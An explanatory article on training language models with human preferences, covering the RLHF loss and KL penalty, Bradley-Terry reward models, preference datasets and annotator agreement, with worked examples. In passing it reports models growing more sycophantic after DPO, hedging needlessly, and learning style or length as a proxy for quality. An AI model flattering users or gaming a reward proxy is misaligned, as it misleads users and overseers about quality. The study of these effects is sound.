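# Training language models on human preferences as an optimisation problem

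## The optimisation problem and its parts

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. By the time it begins, the model can already continue almost any sort of text and answer instructions. Developers then train it towards behaviour they want but have no formula for, such as refusing a dangerous request without lecturing the person who made it. They rely on judgements, mostly records of which of two answers somebody preferred. The best-known methods are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference-training methods differ considerably in how they work, but they all adjust the model to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible.

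### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to each of its tokens. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) starts from this product and defines the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as the probability of the prompt and response together, divided by the probability of the prompt alone. This is usually written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where it denotes a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability. A language model is a policy in this sense if we treat the entire response as the action.

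A response of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log-probability. Taking the logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum. A response with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, and any less likely response has a negative log-probability.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and an instruction-tuned model gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Developers freeze a copy of this model before preference training starts. They measure how far the trained policy drifts from this copy, which is called the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

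### What instruction tuning can express

After pretraining on internet text, a model does not yet behave like an assistant. In an example from Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026), such a model may continue a prompt asking for the capital of France with a question about the capital of Germany. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that one quiz question usually follows another in the training text.

Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model on prompts paired with good responses, minimising the negative log-likelihood, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, of each response given its prompt. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, gives the same quantity as the training objective for language models in general, but instruction tuning computes it on chosen answers instead of general internet text. The effect is large, and preference training depends on it. *RLHF Deciphered*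 (2024) describes the instruction-tuned model as a robust initial policy, without which the later optimisation works less well.

But the negative log-likelihood uses only the fact that a response occurred in the data. If the example answer to the three-response prompt is C, a model that gives C a probability of 0.9 and A the remaining 0.1 has the same loss as a model that gives the remaining 0.1 to B, $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.105$. The loss doesn't reflect whether people much prefer B to A, and it doesn't mark A as an answer to avoid. The example answer also may not be the best one. If six writers in ten produced A, three produced B and one produced C, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces exactly those proportions.

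*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) makes much the same criticism of training summarisers on human-written summaries. Maximum likelihood does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, and it rewards the model for imitating poor demonstrations as well as good ones. The paper adds that a model trained to continue human text has to continue its own text in use, so its errors can build up.

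*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the gap between likelihood and quality. The team's instruction-tuned models began to overfit after one pass over the data, as measured by loss on held-out examples, but people's ratings of the answers kept improving with more passes, and the team trained for sixteen.

### A goal known only through judgements

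*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. Its example is a robot that should scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write "well scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple substitute will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want. A person can still watch two short clips and say which is better. The difficulty is arguably greater with text, since much of what makes an answer good, such as its tone, its tact and what it leaves out, is hard to express as a formula.

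To turn such choices into something a computer can optimise, Christiano and colleagues treat them as evidence of a hidden number. Each behaviour has a latent reward that nobody observes, and the higher it is, the more often people choose that behaviour. The link from reward to choice runs through the logistic function,

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

which turns any number into a probability: $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, and $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $z$ is the difference between two responses' rewards. Let A, B and C have latent rewards 0, 1 and 2. People then choose B over A about 73% of the time and C over A about 88% of the time. The reference model's favourite answer is the one people like least.

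The simplest way to use comparisons is to train the model to imitate the preferred responses. A person repeatedly picks one of two responses drawn from the reference model, and the picks become the data for instruction tuning. In the example, this moves the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16. This is an improvement, but A is still the most common response because it appears in so many of the comparisons and is often compared only with itself. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that imitating preferred samples raises the win rate, the chance that a response from the trained model beats one from a fixed comparison model, by an amount that depends on how much the initial model's responses differ in appeal. When the model has more than two possible responses, this procedure cannot bring the win rate to its maximum. Stricter filtering helps, though how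 much still depends on what the initial model produces.

Experiments support this, with some reservations. *ORPO* (2024) reports a pilot in which OPT-350M, a small open model, was trained only on the preferred responses in a dataset of dialogue comparisons. The log-probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the preferred ones. Two answers to the same question share a topic and most of their vocabulary, so making one more likely tends to make the other more likely too, at the expense of strings that resemble neither. The loss has no term that lowers the probability of the rejected responses.

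*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) used the same UltraFeedback data to compare imitating the winning responses with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the compared pairs without a separate reward model. Imitation did clearly worse. The paper attributes this partly to the data, because UltraFeedback was never meant to provide answers to imitate and even its winning responses make poor demonstrations. The gap therefore reflects this weakness in the data as well as the limits of imitation.

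### The loss and its terms

What preference training needs, then, is an objective in which responses can be better or worse by degrees. In words:

loss = − expected reward + β × divergence from the reference model + weighted costs + other regularisers.

In symbols, with $D$ for the collection of prompts:

$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, C_i(\pi) + \sum_j \mu_j\, R_j(\pi)$$

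The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the policy's responses to them. The latent reward cannot be observed directly, so in practice $r$ is the output of a reward model, a network fitted to the comparisons.

The reward term moves probability towards responses that people are likely to prefer. The divergence term keeps the policy near the reference model, whose text is fluent and similar to the reward model's training data. Each $C_i$, weighted by $\lambda_i$, penalises something that developers score separately and want to limit, such as harm. The remaining regularisers $R_j$, with weights $\mu_j$, protect properties that the reward does not measure, such as the ability to predict ordinary prose.

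Divergence here means Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single prompt,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model compares how likely each response is under the two. It is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The order of the two distributions matters, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the reference model answers C with probability 0.1, a policy that always answers C has a divergence of $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$ from it. With the roles swapped, the divergence is infinite, because the reference model often gives answers that this policy never gives. Preference training generally uses the version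 that averages over the trained policy's responses, known as the reverse KL.

The coefficient β sets the exchange rate between reward and drift. Here are three policies for the example prompt, with no costs or further regularisers:

| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL divergence | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
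| Mixture (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 1.0 | 0.24 | −0.76 | −0.98 |
| Always C (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 2.30 | 0.30 | −1.77 |

At β = 1, the policy that always gives the best answer, C, has a higher loss than the unchanged reference model, and the mixture has a lower loss than both. At β = 0.1, the penalty for drifting from the reference model is small, so "always C" has the lowest loss of the three. A fourth policy, the KL-regularised optimum, has the lowest possible loss at each β. It reweights the reference model's probabilities by exp(reward/β).

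Published methods use only some parts of the template. In the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues maximise the reward minus β times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability, plus γ times the log-probability of text from the pretraining data. With the sign reversed, this is the template with one extra regulariser and no cost. They added the pretraining term after RLHF lowered the model's scores on reading comprehension, French-to-English translation and other tests. The term reversed most of that decline without lowering labellers' preference for the answers. The objective had no separate term for harm. The team prioritised helpfulness during training, even when a request was potentially harmful, but asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

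Ziegler and colleagues describe an accident that shows the separate effects of the reward and the KL penalty. A change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training favoured the lowest-rated text while keeping the output close to natural language. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model learned to write only those, however innocent the opening.

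### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

The method was first used on tasks that didn't involve language. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents in Atari games and a physics simulator. People chose between pairs of clips of the agents' behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the agents to maximise it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

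Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They added a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which they took from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others. With 5,000 comparisons, they could change the style of the model's story continuations so that people preferred them to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well, as even after 60,000 labels the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, which the researchers took as a sign that the labellers were not judging the summaries as intended.

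Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation in 2020 with larger models, closer supervision of the labellers and a public dataset of 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on human feedback, to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on demonstrations. For the larger of their two feedback-trained models, longer summaries accounted for about a third of its advantage over models trained only on demonstrations.

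In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, extending the method from a single task to whatever customers typed. They used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for instruction tuning, 33,000 prompts with ranked answers for the reward model and 31,000 prompts without human labels for the reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

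### Where the stage sits now

*InstructGPT*'s three steps (instruction tuning, reward model, reinforcement learning) are still the textbook outline, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that production systems rarely run them as a single pass; teams keep revising the preference data and reward models. A large related area is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program supplies the reward by checking whether a mathematical answer matches the reference or code passes its tests. Because RLVR uses these checks instead of a reward model that estimates human preferences, it suits mathematics and programming but offers little help in judging whether a condolence letter has the right tone.

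Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, places preference training between instruction tuning and RLVR. By the *RLHF Book*'s count, it uses about a million examples for instruction tuning, about a million preference pairs, and some 10,000 prompts for RLVR. For its 2025 reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek started with a round of training on example reasoning, followed by a long run of reinforcement learning on checkable problems and another round of instruction tuning on about 800,000 samples. Preferences enter only in the last step, a run that combines reward models for general quality with program-checked rewards. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a much smaller model, describes a single pass of DPO on roughly 18,000 pairs after distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning alternating elsewhere in the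 pipeline. The makers of the leading commercial models have not published their full recipes, so the open ones are the best available guide to how those models are trained, though they may not match closely.

Even a small training stage can noticeably change a model's behaviour. Olmo 3, another Allen Institute model family, follows the same order as Tülu 3, with DPO in the middle. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's preference data consist of 125,000 pairs built by a fixed heuristic, another 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 picked the preferred and rejected responses from a pool generated by 23 open models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after the DPO stage, and the later reinforcement learning did not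 reverse the increase. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone gave a lower rate than training on the heuristic pairs alone, so at least part of the effect depends on which comparisons go into the loss.

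## What a preference dataset specifies and what it leaves open

A preference dataset is a list of records, each with a prompt, two or more responses and a judgement about them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, write the probability of a record as a product of three factors:

$$\Pr(x, y_A, y_B, \ell) = \Pr(x)\;\Pr(y_A, y_B \mid x)\;\Pr(\ell \mid x, y_A, y_B)$$

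Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the responses and $\ell$ is the label that records the winner. The preferences that the dataset captures depend on the annotators, who are the last factor, and also on the prompts and responses, which whoever builds the dataset chooses. A preference can show up in the labels only if the prompts are relevant to it and the responses differ on it.

### Two collections, from 2022 and 2025

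For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customer submissions to OpenAI's API, and labellers wrote a few more. The data were over 96% English. Most of the responses came from instruction-tuned models, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. About 40 contractors judged the responses after passing a screening test for sensitivity to what different groups prefer and skill at spotting harmful text.

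Each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so one ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. Ranking nine responses is much quicker than making 36 separate judgements, but the comparisons are not independent, because a contractor who misreads one response can get up to eight of them wrong.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent collection from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It contains 40,476 comparisons: 46% on general topics, 22% on code, 20% in languages other than English and 12% on science and engineering. The prompts come from ShareGPT and WildChat, two public collections of conversations with chatbots. Seventeen models wrote the responses, and each pair came from two different models. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Science annotators needed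 a relevant degree, and code annotators needed work experience as software engineers. Three to five people judged each pair, and each gave a reason in one or two sentences. They could search the internet but not consult a language model.

Some of the preferences in the dataset come directly from its guidelines. Annotators had to check whether code had enough comments and followed established style, so a model trained on these labels will probably comment its code even for users who don't want comments. The team also filtered out unsafe prompts and responses before annotation, so the dataset contains very little information about when to refuse.

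Buyers and vendors of annotation agree on detailed instructions that normally never leave the laboratory, according to Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his book. OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy. One instruction was to reward epistemic humility, which Ouyang and colleagues suspect is partly why the model hedged on simple questions with fairly clear answers. This could have happened even if every label was correct. Labellers could have preferred hedged answers mostly where the facts were uncertain, and the model could still have learned to hedge more widely than anyone intended.

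### From a judgement to a label

The simplest label records which of two responses the annotator preferred, and graded scales also record by how much. HelpSteer3 uses a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, early work on Claude used eight points with no tie, and the public voting site LMArena allows ties. Lambert notes that almost everyone then reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" for training, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. Other datasets record more detail. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, each judged by two people with a graduate degree in the field and two ordinary crowdworkers. They recorded the strength of their preference and gave separate verdicts on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

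*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, includes a test on HelpSteer3 data of how much information is lost when feedback is reduced to plain choices. The choices alone carried most of the information needed to recover the annotators' combined preference, and scores and written comments added only a little. This is not very surprising, since the target was itself a preference. The comments were more useful for explaining how strong a preference was and why annotators disagreed.

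Some labels, such as a thumbs up or down, apply to a single response rather than a comparison. The UltraFeedback dataset started from ratings of single responses, which its users turn into pairs by matching a high-rated response with a low-rated one. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 labels inferred from Reddit. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than another and still has the higher score. The timing matters because the older comment had longer to collect votes. Nobody asked the voters which comment was more helpful, and they may have upvoted one only because it was funny.

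A program can label the preferred response when the requirement is narrow. In Lambert's example, a model describes the ocean twice, once with an instruction to use only lowercase letters and once without it, and a few lines of code pick the version that complies.

Developers also use language models as judges. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and compares responses using principles written by people. Anyone can read these principles, which form part of the specification, but how the model applies them is still hard to inspect. GPT-4 supplied the judgements for two large datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. Wang and colleagues object that such data can be no better than the judge. They report that GPT-4 is 86.0% accurate on RewardBench, a test made of response pairs with a known winner, and that it favours its own responses and those of models trained to respond similarly.

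Wang and colleagues were presenting a human-annotated alternative, so they had a reason to stress these faults. They also dismiss RewardBench a few pages later, partly because GPT-4 had picked the winners for some of its pairs, which would if anything raise GPT-4's score. GPT-4's bias towards its own style seems the more serious problem, because a single judge can repeat the same error throughout a dataset, while individual quirks partly cancel out across thousands of annotators.

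### How far annotators agree

InstructGPT's labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and a second group, hired without the screening test, agreed on 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high for such a complex task. In earlier work by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers who compared summaries agreed 73% of the time.

An agreement rate like this can arise in several ways. Suppose every annotator picks the better response with the same probability $p$. Two annotators then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so a rate of 72.6% implies that $p$ is about 0.84. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.6 in every pair. The same rate would also result if everyone agreed on 45% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, or if 84% of annotators firmly held one taste and 16% the opposite one. Close calls need more labels, guesses should probably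 be thrown out, and conflicting tastes raise the separate problem of whose preferences to follow.

Wang and colleagues report a much higher figure for HelpSteer3, but on a different measure, a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and the weighting used here penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. Before computing it, they kept the three judgements that agreed most for each pair and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. They give this filtering as one reason for the high figure. The filter removes careless work, but also questions on which careful people differ.

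The recorded strength of a preference also seems to depend on which company manages the annotators. The combined scores cluster around −2 and 2 on the general, science and code questions, where Scale AI managed the annotators, and around 0 on the multilingual questions, where another company did. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to express stronger preferences, though they also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, with less difference between the responses.

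People do not fully agree with themselves either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, asked ten participants to repeat some of their comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 cases. Where their first preference had been slight, they did so in 17 of 29 cases, which is not clearly distinguishable from chance. The study is very small and its questions are unusual, but it suggests that some disagreement between annotators would remain even if they all wanted the same thing.

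Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think that many labels do not record preferences at all. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In their analysis of two datasets, leaving out the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

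The argument that annotators may lack stable preferences applies mainly to contested questions, such as political neutrality or emotional support, because people probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Even consistent annotators can produce labels that measure different things. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both would pass a repeat test.

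### Two intentions that fit every label

Even if annotators agreed perfectly, their labels would determine the model's behaviour only on the responses they saw. InstructGPT's reward data contained at most nine responses per prompt and fewer than 300,000 in total, but the trained model can write practically any text. Its behaviour outside the dataset depends on which pattern it learns from the labels, and usually several patterns fit them.

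Take a dataset of factual questions in which every preferred answer makes two more correct points than its rival and is also 100 words longer. Perhaps the annotators cared about accuracy, or perhaps the longer answers simply looked more thorough. Let the reward be

$$r = a \times (\text{correct points}) + b \times (\text{length in units of 50 words}).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preferred answer wins with probability $\sigma(2a + 2b)$. Only the sum of $a$ and $b$ matters, so three different intentions fit the data equally well. They predict different probabilities for a new pair, in which a concise answer makes two more correct points than a padded one that is 100 words longer. The concise answer wins with probability $\sigma(2a - 2b)$.

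| What the annotators wanted | Probability of each label in the dataset | Probability that the concise answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Both equally ($a = b = 0.5$) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Length only ($a = 0$, $b = 1$) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

More data of the same kind would not distinguish between the three rewards, because each additional pair has the same probability under all of them. The choice between them matters a good deal once training begins. If the learned reward counts length and correct points equally, another 50 words raise the score as much as another correct point, and a language model can add words far more easily than facts.

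It helps to collect pairs in which the more accurate answer is also the shorter one. Each time that answer wins, the odds of "accuracy only" against "length only" rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. Three wins in a row raise them about 400-fold. But accurate answers may also sound more confident, cite more sources or have tidier formatting, and the people who build a dataset can separate such qualities from accuracy only if they think to do so.

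Real datasets have the same ambiguity. Length explained part of the success of Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, and Movva and colleagues call it a well-known preference in many datasets. They hold length constant in their own analysis because features that mostly stand in for it would otherwise appear to be preferences.

### What datasets reward in practice

Movva and colleagues wanted to describe what preference data reward without deciding in advance what to look for. They turned the two responses in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input with a few active features, to break each difference down into about four of 32 possible features. GPT-5 described each feature in words, based on pairs in which the feature was especially strong, and the researchers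 discarded descriptions that failed a check on other pairs. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed a response's predicted chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.

They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
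|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by visitors to a public site) | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (early dialogue data from Anthropic) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Practical steps instead of advice on mindset | +17 |
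| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit (Stanford Human Preferences) | Informal language or slang | +7 |

Direct, relevant answers and structured formatting were preferred in nearly every dataset, but many other preferences varied. For example, flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred in the Reddit and LMArena data but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix several such datasets for training, so some of these preferences will conflict.

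The method also shows how much the choice of responses matters. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, and these differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment prompted one model for four responses with diverse values, and these differed in what they recommended. If both responses in every PRISM pair took a secular view of some question, the dataset could not show whether people preferred a religious view, however many annotators took part.

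These features explain many of the choices, but far from all. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, they averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. In one dataset, annotators explained some of their choices, and 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair being compared. The rate was 33.3% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones. An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), uses language models to find written principles that would account for the choices. Movva and colleagues report that their method finds more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences.

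A feature can be more common in winning responses without being the reason they won, as Movva and colleagues point out. In Community Alignment, annotators tended to reject responses that brought up sustainability. They were probably penalising answers that went off topic, because when the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. A dislike of environmental advice would also be odd among these annotators, 75% of whom place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A model trained on these labels could nonetheless learn to avoid the subject altogether, even when a user asks about it. To find out what annotators responded to, researchers would have to change one feature of a response, keep everything else fixed and ask people to choose again.

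Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, intervened on a model rather than on people's judgements. They froze the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and trained a small add-on that could only turn the model's internal features up or down. The add-on learned from UltraFeedback pairs by minimising a loss computed directly on the preferred and rejected responses. The researchers then had a language model sort the features into those related to style, such as lists and punctuation, and those related to alignment, such as honesty and safety.

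Training reduced the smaller model's loss from 6.99 to 2.58. When the researchers switched off the changes to style features, the loss rose to 5.12, while switching off the changes to alignment features raised it only to 2.63. They conclude that the model learned to treat good presentation as a substitute for quality. Style mattered less in the larger model, where training reduced the loss from 6.09 to 2.46. The loss rose to 3.21 without the style changes, to 2.67 without the alignment changes and to 4.10 without either, so more than half of the improvement remained when both were switched off.

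There are other reasons to be careful with this result. The labels came from a reward model, so the experiment does not directly show what people were rewarding. The automatic sorting of features agreed only moderately with human sorting. The add-on also badly damaged the models' writing. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Features that lower the loss in a model this impaired may not be the ones ordinary preference training relies on. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found features for ethical considerations and careful calculation that raised the score in a reward model trained on a different dataset. But they present these as selected examples and do not measure how much such features matter compared with style.

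A developer can sometimes correct a dataset without knowing why annotators chose as they did. Movva and colleagues found LMArena pairs in which visitors had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, and reversed the labels of the 1,000 clearest cases. The new labels reflected the researchers' own judgement that the refusals should win. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the right response on 8.9% of the safety questions in a standard test, where guessing would score 25%. After the change, it scored 46.2%, and its results on other subjects stayed about the same.

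## Learning a reward from comparisons

In the example of responses A, B and C, the latent rewards were known and were used to calculate how often people would choose each response. Developers instead have people's choices and must infer the rewards from them. They also need a network that can assign rewards to responses nobody has compared.

### From choices to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model assigns every response a positive strength. The chance that people choose one of two responses is its share of their combined strength. As the RLHF Book shows, writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this share into the logistic function of a reward difference. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$, then

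$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

Maximum likelihood selects the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its $N$ records. Taking the logarithm, reversing the sign and averaging gives the reward-model loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

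Here $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one and $\theta$ the network's weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this as logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to reward differences. The network is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a new final layer that computes one number from the network's internal state at the last token.

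The derivative of a pair's loss with respect to $\Delta$, the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, is $-(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$. Its size is the probability the network currently gives to the rejected response being preferred, and each training step increases $\Delta$ in proportion to that probability.

| Current gap $\Delta$ | Predicted chance of the recorded choice | Loss | Size of the gradient |
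|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Pairs that the network already ranks correctly and confidently therefore contribute little to training. This is efficient if the labels are right, but a mislabelled pair keeps a gradient close to 1 for as long as the network ranks the pair the other way. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of any choice then never falls below 5%, so a single label adds at most about 3.0 to the loss.

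### Recovering the rewards of A, B and C

With the example's rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, people choose B over A about 73% of the time, C over B equally often, and C over A about 88% of the time. The inverse of the logistic function is the logarithm of the odds, so applying it to these rates gives the differences in reward: $\log(0.731/0.269) \approx 1$ and $\log(0.881/0.119) \approx 2$. Setting A's reward to 0 then recovers the original rewards.

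Any two of these rates determine the third, because the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. Suppose people instead chose C over A 95% of the time, with the other rates unchanged. The log-odds for that pair would be 2.94, and no three rewards could reproduce all the rates. With equally many comparisons of each pair, maximum likelihood would give about 1.19 for each of the two smaller gaps, and the predicted rates of 77%, 77% and 91% would all be somewhat wrong.

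The logistic curve is an assumption. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from a more general model, in which each response has a distribution of scores, and shows that Bradley-Terry is the special case where the difference between two scores follows a logistic distribution. If the difference followed a normal distribution instead, rates of 73% and 88% would imply gaps of 0.62 and 1.18 standard deviations, so the larger gap would be slightly less than twice the smaller one. Telling the two curves apart at these rates would take a great many comparisons, though they differ more when one response almost always wins.

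Estimating a gap from one pair also takes more labels than developers can usually afford. After 100 comparisons of A with B, the estimated gap of 1 still has a standard error of about 0.23. Real datasets have only a few judgements per pair, often just one. The network compensates by pooling evidence across thousands of prompts, so a response's reward depends mostly on comparisons of other text.

### What the comparisons leave open

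Adding 5 to the rewards of A, B and C changes none of the predicted choices. *A-IPO* (2025) notes that any term that depends only on the prompt cancels, for rankings as well as pairs. The rewards are therefore known only up to a constant for each prompt, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not mean that the first answer is better. The constant does not change the KL-regularised optimum, because it multiplies the probabilities of all responses by the same factor, which disappears when they are rescaled to sum to 1. But it can mislead a developer who filters a dataset by keeping every response above a fixed score.

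Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, examine how much unlimited data can reveal about a reward function. They group together reward functions that would generate the same data, since no learning method could tell them apart. In their setting, an agent moves through a series of states and collects reward at each step. If people compare only complete sequences, many ways of dividing the total reward among the steps predict the same choices. The same applies to a language model if each token counts as a step. Skalse and colleagues also allow comparisons between sequences with different starting points, so the total reward is known except for a single constant added to every sequence. Preference datasets compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

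One of their results is that noisy choices can reveal more than perfectly consistent ones. If everyone always chose C over B and B over A, the data would show only the order, and rewards of 0, 1 and 10 for A, B and C would fit as well as 0, 1 and 2. When choices follow the Bradley-Terry rates, how often people choose the lower-reward response reveals the size of each reward gap. These gaps matter a good deal in training. With the reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from the earlier example and β = 1, the KL-regularised optimum gives C a probability of 34% under rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and more than 99.9% under rewards of 0, 1 and 10.

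Skalse and colleagues caution that this result depends on unlimited data and on people making errors in exactly the assumed way. Even small departures from that assumption distort the estimated gaps. If people chose at random a tenth of the time and followed the Bradley-Terry rates otherwise, C would beat A in 84% of comparisons, and a model that didn't account for the random choices would estimate a gap of 1.7 instead of 2.

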